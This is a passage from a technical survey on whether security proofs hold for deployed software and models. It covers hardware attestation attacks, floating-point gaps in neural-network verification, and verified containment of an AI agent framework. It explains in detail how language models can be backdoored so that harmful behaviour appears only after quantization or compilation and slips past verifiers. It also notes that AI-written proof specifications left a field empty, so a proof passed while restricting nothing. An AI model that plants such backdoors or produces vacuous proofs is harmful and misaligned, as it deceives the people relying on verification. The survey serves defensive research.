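The verifier may also be communicating with the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attested TLS, which adds attestation to the usual protocol for encrypted connections. An attacker can divert a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp was among the affected products.

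### Inside an encrypted loader

Some makers also encrypt the program, to keep its contents secret or to make tampering harder. The file then contains a small readable program, the stub, and an encrypted payload. It starts as follows:

1. The stub runs. It can't be encrypted itself, because the processor has to execute it.
2. The stub gets the key. The key may be in the stub, come from a server or a user, or come from a security chip that releases it only if $m$ has the right value.
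3. The stub decrypts the payload into memory. It should use authenticated encryption, which detects any change to the ciphertext (the encrypted data). With ordinary encryption, altered ciphertext may simply decrypt to altered instructions.
4. The stub makes that memory executable and no longer writable.
5. The stub erases the key and jumps to the payload's first instruction.

AMD loads its encrypted firmware in a similar way, with a chain of keys. According to Shen and Qin, a key in the boot ROM decrypts a second key from the flash chip. The second key decrypts a separate key for each firmware module, and that key decrypts the module.

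Suppose the maker has proved a theorem about the payload's image $I$, the exact bytes that should be in memory, and has encrypted $I$ with key $k$ to get ciphertext $c$. Let $t_0$ be the moment when the stub jumps to the payload, and $R$ the memory that should hold it. To connect the proof to the running program, the maker needs this theorem about the stub:

$$\mathrm{Key}=k \,\wedge\, \mathrm{File}=c \;\Rightarrow\; \forall t \ge t_0:\ \mathrm{Mem}_t(R)=I \,\wedge\, \neg\mathrm{Writable}_t(R)$$

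The maker has to prove that, with the right key and intact ciphertext, the memory contains exactly the proved image from the jump onwards and nothing can write to it. The maker also has to prove that the stub jumps to the right address, and that it never jumps if the key is wrong or the ciphertext has been altered. Cryptography can guarantee this last property only up to a negligible probability, since a forgery could succeed by chance.

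The payload's proof also depends on assumptions about the payload's starting state. The theorem about the JavaScript engine SafeJIT, for example, starts from the state just after Linux loads the file. A stub may leave different values in the registers or less room on the stack, so the maker has to show that the state at $t_0$ satisfies those assumptions.

The theorem about the stub can fail in several ways:

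- Many systems load programs at random addresses and adjust the bytes to match. The memory then holds a relocated version of $I$, which the payload's proof must also cover.
- The same physical memory may have two addresses. If the stub write-protects only one of them, code can still change the payload through the other.
- The request to change permissions can fail. If the stub ignores the error, the memory stays writable.
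- The stub may check the file and then read it again to decrypt it, which gives an attacker time to swap it in between.
- The operating system can make the memory writable again whenever it likes, so the theorem has to assume that it doesn't.
- An attacker can replace the stub. The theorem is about the original stub, so secure boot or attestation has to cover it.

### What encryption costs

Outside reviewers can't disassemble an encrypted payload or check that a published proof refers to its bytes. They have to rely on the maker, or on an auditor who has seen the decrypted program. The auditor can publish the hash of the image $I$, and attestation could then show customers that a machine has loaded an image with that hash. Customers still have to trust the auditor, whereas they could check an unencrypted file themselves.

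Encryption also offers little protection against the person who has the machine. If the key reaches the machine in software, that person can pause the program at the right moment and copy the key or the decrypted program from memory. If all devices share one key, one owner who succeeds can expose the program for everyone. Encrypted model weights have the same problem.

Keeping decryption inside the processor makes this much harder, but not impossible. AMD's processors internally decrypt updates to their microcode, the low-level code that controls how they carry out some instructions. *SKYFALL*, an attack disclosed in November 2026, recovered decrypted updates from data left in the processor's cache.

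### What obfuscation can and can't hide

Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that people can run it but can't understand it. Commercial tools scramble names, instructions and control flow, which slows readers down but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can obfuscate every program perfectly. They counted obfuscation as perfect if anything a person can feasibly work out from the obfuscated code could also be worked out from a sealed box that only takes inputs and returns outputs.

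The idea behind the proof uses two small programs. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be long random numbers:

$$C(x) = \begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } x=\alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad D(P) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P(\alpha)=\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$C$ outputs $\beta$ when given the right passcode. $D$ takes the code of another program $P$ as input and runs $P$ on $\alpha$.

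Someone with obfuscated versions of both $C$ and $D$ can run $D$ on the code of $C$. $D$ returns 1, because the obfuscated $C$ still behaves like $C$. If a program that always returns 0 replaces $C$, then $D$ returns 0, so a person with the code can tell the two cases apart immediately.

A person with sealed boxes can't do this, because they have no code to feed to $D$, and $C$ returns 0 for almost every input they try. If $\alpha$ has 128 bits, a billion guesses have about a $3 \times 10^{-30}$ chance of finding it. Barak and colleagues combined the two programs into one that no method can perfectly obfuscate.

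The counterexample is artificial, and the result doesn't rule out hiding the secrets of particular programs. But even perfect obfuscation wouldn't protect the door lock from someone who has a copy of the program and its stored secret, because they could run it on all 10,000 codes.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If $P$ and $Q$ have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody should feasibly be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart:

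$$\forall x:\ P(x)=Q(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathcal{O}(P) \approx \mathcal{O}(Q)$$

This is strong enough to hide a secret, such as the long random code $\alpha$ that opens a lock. Program $P$ stores $\alpha$ and tests whether $x = \alpha$. Program $Q$ stores only $f(\alpha)$ and tests whether $f(x) = f(\alpha)$, where $f$ never maps two inputs to the same result and is infeasible to reverse. Both accept only $\alpha$. Nobody can feasibly find $\alpha$ from $Q$, obfuscated or not, so nobody can feasibly find it from the obfuscated $P$ either, since doing so would tell the two obfuscated programs apart. The obfuscated $P$ therefore hides its secret at least as well as any equivalent program of the same size.

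Researchers proposed the first candidate construction for indistinguishability obfuscation in 2013, and in 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build one from well-studied cryptographic assumptions. These constructions are impractical for ordinary software because they make programs much larger and slower. Even a practical version wouldn't stop someone who controls the machine from replacing the jump after `check`, because obfuscation hides what a routine contains but doesn't ensure that the program acts on its result.

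### Trusted execution hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware protects from the rest. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) cites an industry definition that requires data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity. The protection is meant to hold even if an attacker controls all the other software, including the operating system and the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. The processor encrypts the protected data before writing it to main memory and provides attestation, a report to customers of what it has loaded.

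*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, lists what customers still have to trust, including AMD, its firmware, the encryption methods and the company that houses the machine, which must refrain from physical attacks. In a cloud data centre, that company usually also runs the hypervisor, so customers have to trust its technicians even though they treat its software as untrusted. The hardware also does not prevent bugs in the program it protects, so a customer who wants to grant access only to the right code needs both the hardware and the proof.

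The current memory encryption has two weaknesses. It is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. It also lacks freshness, so the processor can't distinguish the latest data from an older version that decrypts just as well. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), SGX on consumer PCs varied the encryption with every write and resisted attacks that exploit these weaknesses. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave up this protection on servers to increase the encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

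### Physical attacks for less than $1,000

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks that exploit these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and write access to memory that SGX protects; also broke SEV-SNP |
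| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a virtual machine under SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Control of protected memory under TDX; forged TDX attestation |

The figures for Battering RAM and WireTap come from SecurityWeek and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron.

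The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks read encrypted memory traffic without changing it. A program that creates a digital signature repeatedly reads table entries chosen according to its secret key. Because the memory encryption is deterministic, an attacker can record the ciphertext of every entry and later recognise which one the program has read. Chuang and colleagues used this to extract signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code. Proving that code is constant-time doesn't rule out this attack, because the constant-time property doesn't account for an attacker who can see whether two encrypted values are equal.

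Chuang and colleagues also extracted a fully updated Intel machine's key for certifying its attestation keys. Anyone with this key can create attestation reports for software running unprotected on any computer. A verifier that accepts every genuine Intel machine therefore depends on the security of the worst-guarded one. The researchers also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and ran a chatbot's interface without protection while customers' checks succeeded.

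Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with memory. Battering RAM makes two addresses refer to the same physical location, which is impractical on DDR5 memory. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, instead made the memory silently ignore selected writes, so the processor reads old data and accepts it as current. All the theorems about binaries assume that a read returns the last value written, apart from some reordering between processor cores. DDRop breaks that assumption without changing the program file.

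Under TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory and restore the original state, so the victim saw nothing unusual. They also gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and it passed attestation. Installing the interposer takes minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

Intel and AMD don't regard such attacks as flaws in their products. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop physical attackers, and that it would not issue a vulnerability record. It recommended an optional integrity mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop's forged attestation works in that mode too. Intel kept the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory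 Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Current processors probably can't be fixed, since Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption.

The makers have always excluded physical attacks, so their replies are consistent. But some customers use this hardware because they don't trust the machine's owner. Some blockchain networks, for example, let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation. For them, the protection against a determined owner was always weaker than attestation made it appear. After TEE.fail, several began checking that machines are in secure data centres, or accepting only particular processors. Both steps help, but the networks must again trust whoever guards the building.

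### Attacks through software

Three attacks from 2026 need no interposer. The most serious one for attestation concerns AMD's protection against old firmware. AMD derives each attestation key from a secret root seed and the firmware version:

$$s_{255} = \text{root seed}, \qquad s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Firmware with version number 20 receives $s_{20}$. It can compute $s_{19}$ by hashing $s_{20}$, but it can't compute $s_{21}$, because reversing $H$ is infeasible. So an attacker who breaks old firmware shouldn't be able to forge reports from newer firmware.

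Shen and Qin got around this on EPYC Milan processors by using the boot ROM flaw to run their own code on the security processor. AMD had blocked such code from reading the seed, which is stored in fuses on the chip, but not from changing the fuses. Shen and Qin worked out the seed by changing fuses and observing how the derived keys changed. An attacker who has the seed can forge reports for every firmware version. AMD replied that it didn't need to act because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That isn't convincing, since the versioned keys exist to protect customers after someone has broken old firmware.

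*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on newer AMD processors. SEV-SNP keeps a table of who owns each page of memory, which the security processor fills in during start-up. The attackers, who control the hypervisor and the machine's start-up software, divert these writes to a device such as a graphics card, leaving part of the real table unprotected. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team could read and change a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts on one processor. In a separate test, they made a malicious virtual machine's attestation reports describe a harmless one.

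Skyfall lets a hostile hypervisor read data that a virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache after failing to start. Its discoverers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, though they had modified the test machine to pause while the key was in the registers. AMD treats both Skyfall and Mior as flaws in its products. The Hacker News reports that AMD released low-level fixes dated 12 August and planned to send server makers further updates for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December.

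### Choosing a defence for a particular holder

A lock's maker should first decide whether the owner might attack it. Reproducible builds, signatures and secure boot protect against most realistic tampering if the owner wants the lock to work properly. If the owner might attack it, each lock needs its own secret, and anything that must stay hidden from the owner should be kept on a server.

A cloud customer can reasonably use trusted hardware to protect against a hacked hypervisor or a curious administrator. The customer should require current firmware and check which data centre and which processors the attestation comes from. A contract with the cloud company has to cover the remaining risks.

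| Defence | What has to be true | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | The source and the shared build tools are sound, and the rebuilders are independent | Someone who tampers with the source or the tools |
| Signature | The private key is secret, and the device really checks the signature | A key thief, or a holder who can disable the check |
| Secure boot | The boot ROM is sound, and attackers can't replace its keys | A holder who can switch it off, or anyone who can exploit a boot ROM flaw |
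| Measured boot | The first stage is sound, and someone examines the record | Someone who controls the first stage |
| Remote attestation | The chip's key is secret, and the verifier knows which machine it has reached | Anyone with a leaked attestation key, or someone who diverts the connection |
| Encrypted loader | The holder can't read the key or the decrypted program in memory | A holder who controls the operating system |
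| Commercial obfuscation | Readers give up | A patient reader with good tools |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | The cryptographic assumptions hold, and some equivalent program of the same size hides the secret | A holder who changes the code around the protected routine |
| Trusted execution hardware | The processor and its firmware have no exploitable flaws, and the host refrains from physical attacks | A host with a cheap interposer, or a hostile hypervisor on a machine without the latest fixes |

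## Whether a property proved of a neural network holds in the deployed model

Suppose the lock's maker adds a camera and a neural network that classifies each face as "resident" or "stranger". Attestation could show which network file the lock has loaded. But a proof about the network usually concerns a mathematical function on real numbers, while the lock's chip calculates with rounded numbers, so the function and the chip can classify the same face differently.

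A neural network consists of layers of arithmetic. Each neuron in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. In many networks, it also replaces a negative result with zero, a step called ReLU. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

### What verifiers prove, and for which networks

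The most common property is local robustness. For a network $N$, an input $x$ and a distance $\varepsilon$, it requires

$$\forall x':\ \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(N(x')) = \mathrm{class}(N(x))$$

In words, no input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ gets a different class from $x$. For images, $\varepsilon = 2/255$ usually means that every pixel may change by up to two of 255 brightness steps. The property doesn't guarantee that the class is right. It also covers only small changes to one photo, so a photo of the same person from another angle may get a different class.

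Most verifiers calculate bounds layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, 2a-b)$, where pixel $a$ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and pixel $b$ from 0.1 to 0.3. The result lies between $2 \times 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and $2 \times 0.6 - 0.1 = 1.1$. The verifier uses this range to calculate bounds for the next layer, and continues until it reaches the class scores. If the smallest possible lead of the winning class is above zero, the property holds. If the ranges are too wide to show whether it holds, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, for instance one in which a certain neuron outputs zero and one in which it doesn't.

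*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of the field's annual competition. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers created with Claude in two months, settled 3,108. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), but the image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind language models, had only about 70,000.

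Provable networks are also less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list one that correctly classifies 83.5% of test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. With $\varepsilon = 2/255$, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% and left 6.6% undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For a similar network and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the figures were 57.2% correct and 35.5% certified.

For text, the competition used classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that could serve as safety filters. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers a box around the numbers for one sentence and some rewordings of it. The proof does not cover the language model, and another rewording could fall outside the box.

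Proving something about a language model's answers to all texts is much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. Verifiers that look inside the model can avoid trying every text, but the sequence models in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) have only two layers of width 64.

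A method that takes less computation multiplies $\varepsilon$ by a limit $L$ on how fast the winning class's lead can change, and checks that the lead is larger than $L\varepsilon$. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that researchers have recently applied it to models with a billion parameters. That is a big advance in size, but a guarantee that small input changes don't change a class is little evidence of whether a chatbot's answers are safe.

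### From the analysed network to the chip

Several steps separate the network that a verifier analyses from the one that runs:

1. **Export.** A tool converts the network from the software that trained it into an exchange format such as ONNX.
2. **Compilation.** A deep-learning compiler merges operations and generates code for the target chip.
3. **Quantization.** Another tool stores the weights with fewer bits, so that the model needs less memory.
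4. **Execution.** The chip adds up thousands of products in parallel. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs it processes together.

The order matters because floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for fractions, have limited precision. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Just above $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$, the format can therefore represent only every second whole number. This gives

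$$(2^{24}+1)+1-2^{24} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 2^{24}+(1+1)-2^{24} = 2$$

In the first sum, $2^{24}+1$ falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule rounds it back to $2^{24}$. The second 1 disappears in the same way. In the other sum, adding the two 1s first gives 2, and $2^{24}+2$ is representable. In 64-bit arithmetic both sums give 2.

Suppose the lock opens only when this sum is below 1. In real arithmetic the sum is always 2, so a proof that uses real numbers shows that the lock stays shut. But a chip that adds the terms in the first order gets 0 and opens the lock.

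Trained networks rarely contain huge numbers that cancel out, so rounding normally changes their scores only slightly, which matters only if two classes are almost tied. But someone who controls the weights can make the change as large as they like.

### Experiments with verified networks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for wrong guarantees in ordinary trained networks. They took 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photos that the verifier MIPVerify had verified as robust. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then searched the permitted neighbourhood for an image that a real implementation classified differently. They tried this with five implementations of the same operation and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest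 rounding errors of the five, failed on 25 of the 32 photos. These images were deliberately close to the limit of what MIPVerify could prove, so the failure rate for ordinary photos would be much lower.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a related attack from 2021, in which Zombori and colleagues built networks that exploit rounding errors in the verifier's solver. The attack still fooled three of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested.

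Their own attacks work even if the verifier makes no mistake about the real-number network. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which means that the verifier's guarantees hold for that network, from practical soundness, which requires

$$\forall x' \in D,\ \forall z \in \mathrm{Lead}_E(x'):\ z \ge 0$$

where $D$ is the set of permitted inputs and $\mathrm{Lead}_E(x')$ contains every lead that the winning class could have in the deployment environment $E$. There can be several, because the order of addition may vary from run to run.

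Szász and colleagues took a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy and inserted neurons that add up constants like those above. The total depends on the precision or the order, and it switches the network between normal and wrong answers. One network kept its full accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and fell to 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another reacted to the order of addition, which changed even with the number of images processed together:

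| Software and hardware | Accuracy, one image at a time | Accuracy, ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on the altered networks. All eight detected the backdoor in the table but missed the one that depends on precision. They also missed a harder one based on order, although it never activated in any environment the researchers tried.

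The harder backdoor adds 512 ones, then a huge number $\omega$, then $-\omega$. No rounding occurs in that order, so a verifier that adds the numbers the same way calculates a range containing only 512. But if the chip starts with $\omega$, every 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't help, because it analyzes only one order.

Murray's experiments show that rounding is a minor risk for someone who trained the network themselves but a serious one for a buyer who received it from an untrusted supplier. He tested a certifier that has its own correctness proof and calculates with exact fractions. For three normally trained image classifiers, he found no test image whose certificate 32-bit rounding could invalidate at the usual distances. He then altered each network by adding large constants that almost cancel in real arithmetic. Accuracy fell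 by less than two percentage points, but the certifier issued at least 24, 204 and 370 false certificates for ordinary test images on the three networks.

### Models that change when quantized

Quantization changes the weights far more than ordinary rounding does. A simple version replaces each weight $w$ by the nearest multiple of a step $s$:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

With $s = 0.1$, quantization changes a weight of 0.26 to 0.3. If the lock opens when that weight times an input of 1 exceeds 0.28, it stays shut before quantization and opens afterwards.

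Quantization rounds many different weights to the same value. An attacker can therefore train a model to behave well while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to a harmful model's weight. The published model behaves well when tested, but anyone who quantizes it gets the harmful model.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, did this with several small language models. The original StarCoder-3b wrote code without the tested security flaws 70.5% of the time. The manipulated version would look like an improvement at full precision, where it did so 82.6% of the time, but after 8-bit quantization the rate was only 2.8%. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to nine variants of GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. The attack in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) needs only a disguised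 adapter, a small add-on to a model that may itself be trustworthy.

In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) attacked models that translate English military messages into Ukrainian. In the tests, the models never confused friend and foe at full precision, but did so in up to 85.02% of cases after quantization. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the attack easier to train. The effect also varied between quantization methods and models, so knowing that a model is "4-bit" isn't enough to predict its behaviour.

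These studies tested models and proved no robustness properties, but their results also matter for proofs. Dardini and colleagues prove that two full-precision models can behave differently yet quantize to the same weights. At least one of them must then behave differently from the quantized model, so a proof about full-precision weights does not automatically hold after quantization.

Quantization seems much less dangerous when no attacker is exploiting it. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM* cites a systematic study in which 4-bit quantization largely preserved trustworthiness, though good benchmark scores could hide the remaining risks.

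### Compilers that change a model's answers

Deep-learning compilers rearrange floating-point arithmetic for speed, whereas a verified C compiler such as CompCert has to preserve its results. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example:

$$\frac{(0.1x+0.3)-0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \quad\text{becomes}\quad 0.1x+0.2$$

The verified network and the deployed model give the same outputs in real-number arithmetic, but rounding on a chip can make their outputs differ slightly. Chen and colleagues compared three image classifiers before and after compilation with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime. Compilation always changed the scores, though by less than one millionth, and the predicted class stayed the same for all 100 random test images.

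Such a test may not show that the compiled model is equivalent to the original. Chen and colleagues also built six models in which unmodified compilers activate a backdoor. Before compilation, a particular pattern in the input had no effect, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the pattern produced the attacker's chosen answer every time, while the models' answers to normal inputs stayed the same. The models magnify the tiny differences that compilation introduces, so no step in the build looks faulty.

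Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They found natural triggers in 31 of them, which are input patterns that make the compiled model choose a different class. The search started from inputs on which the top two classes were nearly tied, which makes the result less alarming, but a robustness proof is supposed to cover such inputs as well.

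### Proofs that allow for rounding

One remedy is to include the worst possible rounding error in the proof. Murray's certifier requires

$$\mathrm{lead}(x) - L\varepsilon - (E_x + E_{\mathrm{near}}) > 0$$

where $\mathrm{lead}(x)$ is the lead that the deployed arithmetic produces, $E_x$ limits its rounding error at $x$, and $E_{\mathrm{near}}$ limits the error at every input within $\varepsilon$.

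These limits hold for every order of addition. If a neuron adds $n$ products, and $u$ is the largest relative error of one operation, the total error is at most about

$$\big((1+u)^n - 1\big) \times (\text{sum of the products' absolute values})$$

For the sum of 512 ones, $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24}$, this allows an error of about 1,000, which covers both 512 and 0. The certifier would not certify a network whose decision depended on that sum.

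The check takes milliseconds per input. It rejected every false certificate that Murray had found and few correct ones, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment restored most of the correct certificates it had rejected. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. It handles only networks in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next, a simpler design than a language model's.

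Low precision is another obstacle. When a network adds 1,000 products, the bound on rounding error is about 0.006% of the sum of their absolute values in 32-bit arithmetic, but 63% in the 16-bit format float16, which is too loose to be useful. Language models usually run in formats of 16 bits or fewer.

### Fixing the order of operations

Szász and colleagues note that layer-by-layer bounds are sound for the deployed network if the order of addition is fixed and the verifier follows it exactly, with the same precision and rounding. Servers for language models don't normally fix the order. They process requests in changing groups, split long prompts into pieces and reuse earlier calculations, so the same prompt can produce slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is.

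Some serving software has a special mode to prevent this. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang. In one configuration, vLLM's mode gave identical scores in every test with the model Llama 3.1 8B, but with Gemma 3 4B it failed all 90 tests in which the prompt was split differently.

Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, and proved that, for a fixed model and configuration, the same prompt and random state always give bit-for-bit identical scores. The engine's proof is about 65,000 lines long, and a separate tool checks the routines that run on the graphics processor. In tests with seven models of up to 31 billion parameters, all 5,488 comparisons matched. Large language models can therefore run with a fixed order of operations.

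The proof still assumes that the graphics processor and the compiler for its routines work correctly. On Nvidia chips, that compiler's output passes through ptxas, in which SemiAnalysis' tester found dozens of errors. The theorem also guarantees only repeatability, and Qin and colleagues note that an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy it.

The slowdown depends on the method and is shrinking. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), an early version of order-preserving routines processed about 61.5% fewer tokens per second, and later work cut the loss to about 34%. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's special mode, but more slowly than either program's normal mode. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the size and shape of each group of requests, and achieves 15–324% higher throughput than the order-preserving routines. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the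 report on a large Chinese model, describes the overhead of its own text-generation routines as negligible.

### Proving the quantized or compiled network

A developer can also quantize the network first and then prove the property of the quantized version. If the weights and intermediate results are all integers, addition is exact in any order, as long as no total exceeds the integer format. Jia and Rinard mention networks whose numbers take only two values, for which verifiers can give exact answers, but developers have to design and train a network for such coarse numbers. This approach doesn't yet help with most language models, because formats such as NF4 store the weights in four bits but convert them back to floating-point numbers for the calculation, so the proof would have to cover floating-point arithmetic too.

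Compilation needs its own proof. *TorchLean* (2026) lets people define, run and verify a network in Lean, so the proof and the program share one definition. It does not verify the fast routines for particular chips, which it treats as outside components. For a small network like the one in the lock, the maker could generate C code, prove the property for that code's floating-point arithmetic and compile it with CompCert. For a network the size of a language model, even Vosti's proof does not cover the compiled routines.

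When exact agreement is impractical, *TAO* (2025) describes how to check that a remote computer ran the promised network. The method works with ordinary fast software because it accepts results within a permitted rounding error for each operation, and it traces a dispute to the single operation that exceeded its limit. But permitted errors can still change the predicted class if the top two scores are nearly tied, so a robustness proof would need to show that the top score leads by more than the total permitted error.

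### What to record with a proof

Even the organisers of the verification competition had to choose one configuration. They ran every claimed counterexample in ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on an ordinary processor, and they acknowledge that numerical details can still decide borderline cases. A maker who wants a proof to match a deployed model should record:

- **The property:** the inputs covered, the distance $\varepsilon$ and how it is measured, and any scaling of the image before it reaches the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines a standard language for such properties.
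- **The model:** hashes of the exported network and of the weights after quantization, with the exact quantization method, its settings and any adapters.
- **The build:** the compiler, its version and options, and a hash of the compiled result.
- **The arithmetic:** the number format for weights, products and running totals, the rounding rule, and whether the chip replaces extremely small numbers with zero.
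- **The order of operations:** the processor, software libraries, chosen routines and permitted group sizes, or a statement that the proof covers every order.
- **The verifier:** its version and precision, and whether its guarantee is about real numbers or the deployed arithmetic.

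## Certifying AI systems that other people run

A developer who records the exact weights, number format and order of additions can tie a proof to one deployed model. But many developers publish their weights, and anyone who downloads them can train the model further, remove the software around it or connect it to new tools. A certificate can remain true after these changes only if it is precise about what it covers.

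Suppose the lock's maker adds a language-model assistant to the entry panel. The assistant responds to visitors and can send requests to the panel's software to ring a resident or open the door. The maker could try to certify the model's weights, the surrounding software or the assistant's behaviour in use.

A model's weights are a file that can be identified by its hash. The maker can certify how that file was produced and how it performed in particular tests. Those statements stay true of the original file, but if a recipient changes even one number, the result is a different file that the certification doesn't cover.

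The software around the model includes permission checks, filters that screen questions and answers, and the agent framework, which turns the model's output into actions. This is ordinary code, so people can prove theorems about it, but recipients can also delete it.

Buyers usually care most about how the system behaves in use, for example whether an assistant would ever help a burglar. That behaviour depends on the weights, the software and whatever the recipient adds, such as instructions, documents and tools. Nobody can currently prove a guarantee of this kind for a large language model, so a maker who offers one is relying on tests.

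### A guarantee that holds whatever the model does

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved a guarantee about an agent framework without assuming anything about the model. They verified PocketFlow, a very small framework, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The model requests one of four types of action, and the framework decides whether to carry it out. Three rules limit what the framework may do:

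- It reads files only inside one chosen folder.
- It calls only tools on an approved list.
- It stops after a fixed number of steps.

In the proof, the model is a function with no code that may return any action at any time. The theorem has the form

$$\forall a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots\ \ \forall i:\quad \Pi(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1})$$

where $a_i$ is the action the model requests, $e_i$ is what the framework then does (possibly nothing), $s_i$ and $s_{i+1}$ are the framework's states before and after, and $\Pi$ is the policy. Because the proof covers every sequence of requests, it makes no difference whether the model is confused, malicious or far more capable than today's.

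Dafny first checks that a simple abstract machine obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. It then checks that each step of a more detailed model of PocketFlow matches a step of the abstract machine, much as CompCert's proof matches compiled code with its source.

The lock's maker could use the same method to prove that the software opens the latch only after `check` has accepted a code. A visitor might persuade the assistant to request that the door be opened, but the software would not open the latch without an accepted code.

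The theorem assumes that the model can affect the outside world only through the framework. If the latch also accepts commands from the building's network and the assistant can reach that network, the proof doesn't cover that route. A powerful tool on the approved list causes a similar problem. As Moon and Varshney point out, if a permitted action runs arbitrary commands, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on those commands.

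The theorem also can't cover what the assistant tells people. The assistant could tell a resident that a burglar is a courier, and the resident might open the door.

AI models wrote PocketFlow's specification and proof, using a template the researchers supplied for the safety rules. In one test, the template had no suitable field for what the agent did, and when the models could see the agent's code, they left the nearest field empty. A rule about every item in an empty list is always true, so the proof succeeded even though the rule restricted nothing. Three automatic checks on the quality of the specification missed the problem.

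The guarantee applies only while the model runs inside the PocketFlow framework. Anyone with the weights can load them into another program that has no permission checks. The theorem about PocketFlow would still be true, but it wouldn't cover that program. The guarantee protects residents from the assistant, but it can't stop an owner who wants to use the model for something else.

### How cheaply recipients can undo safeguards

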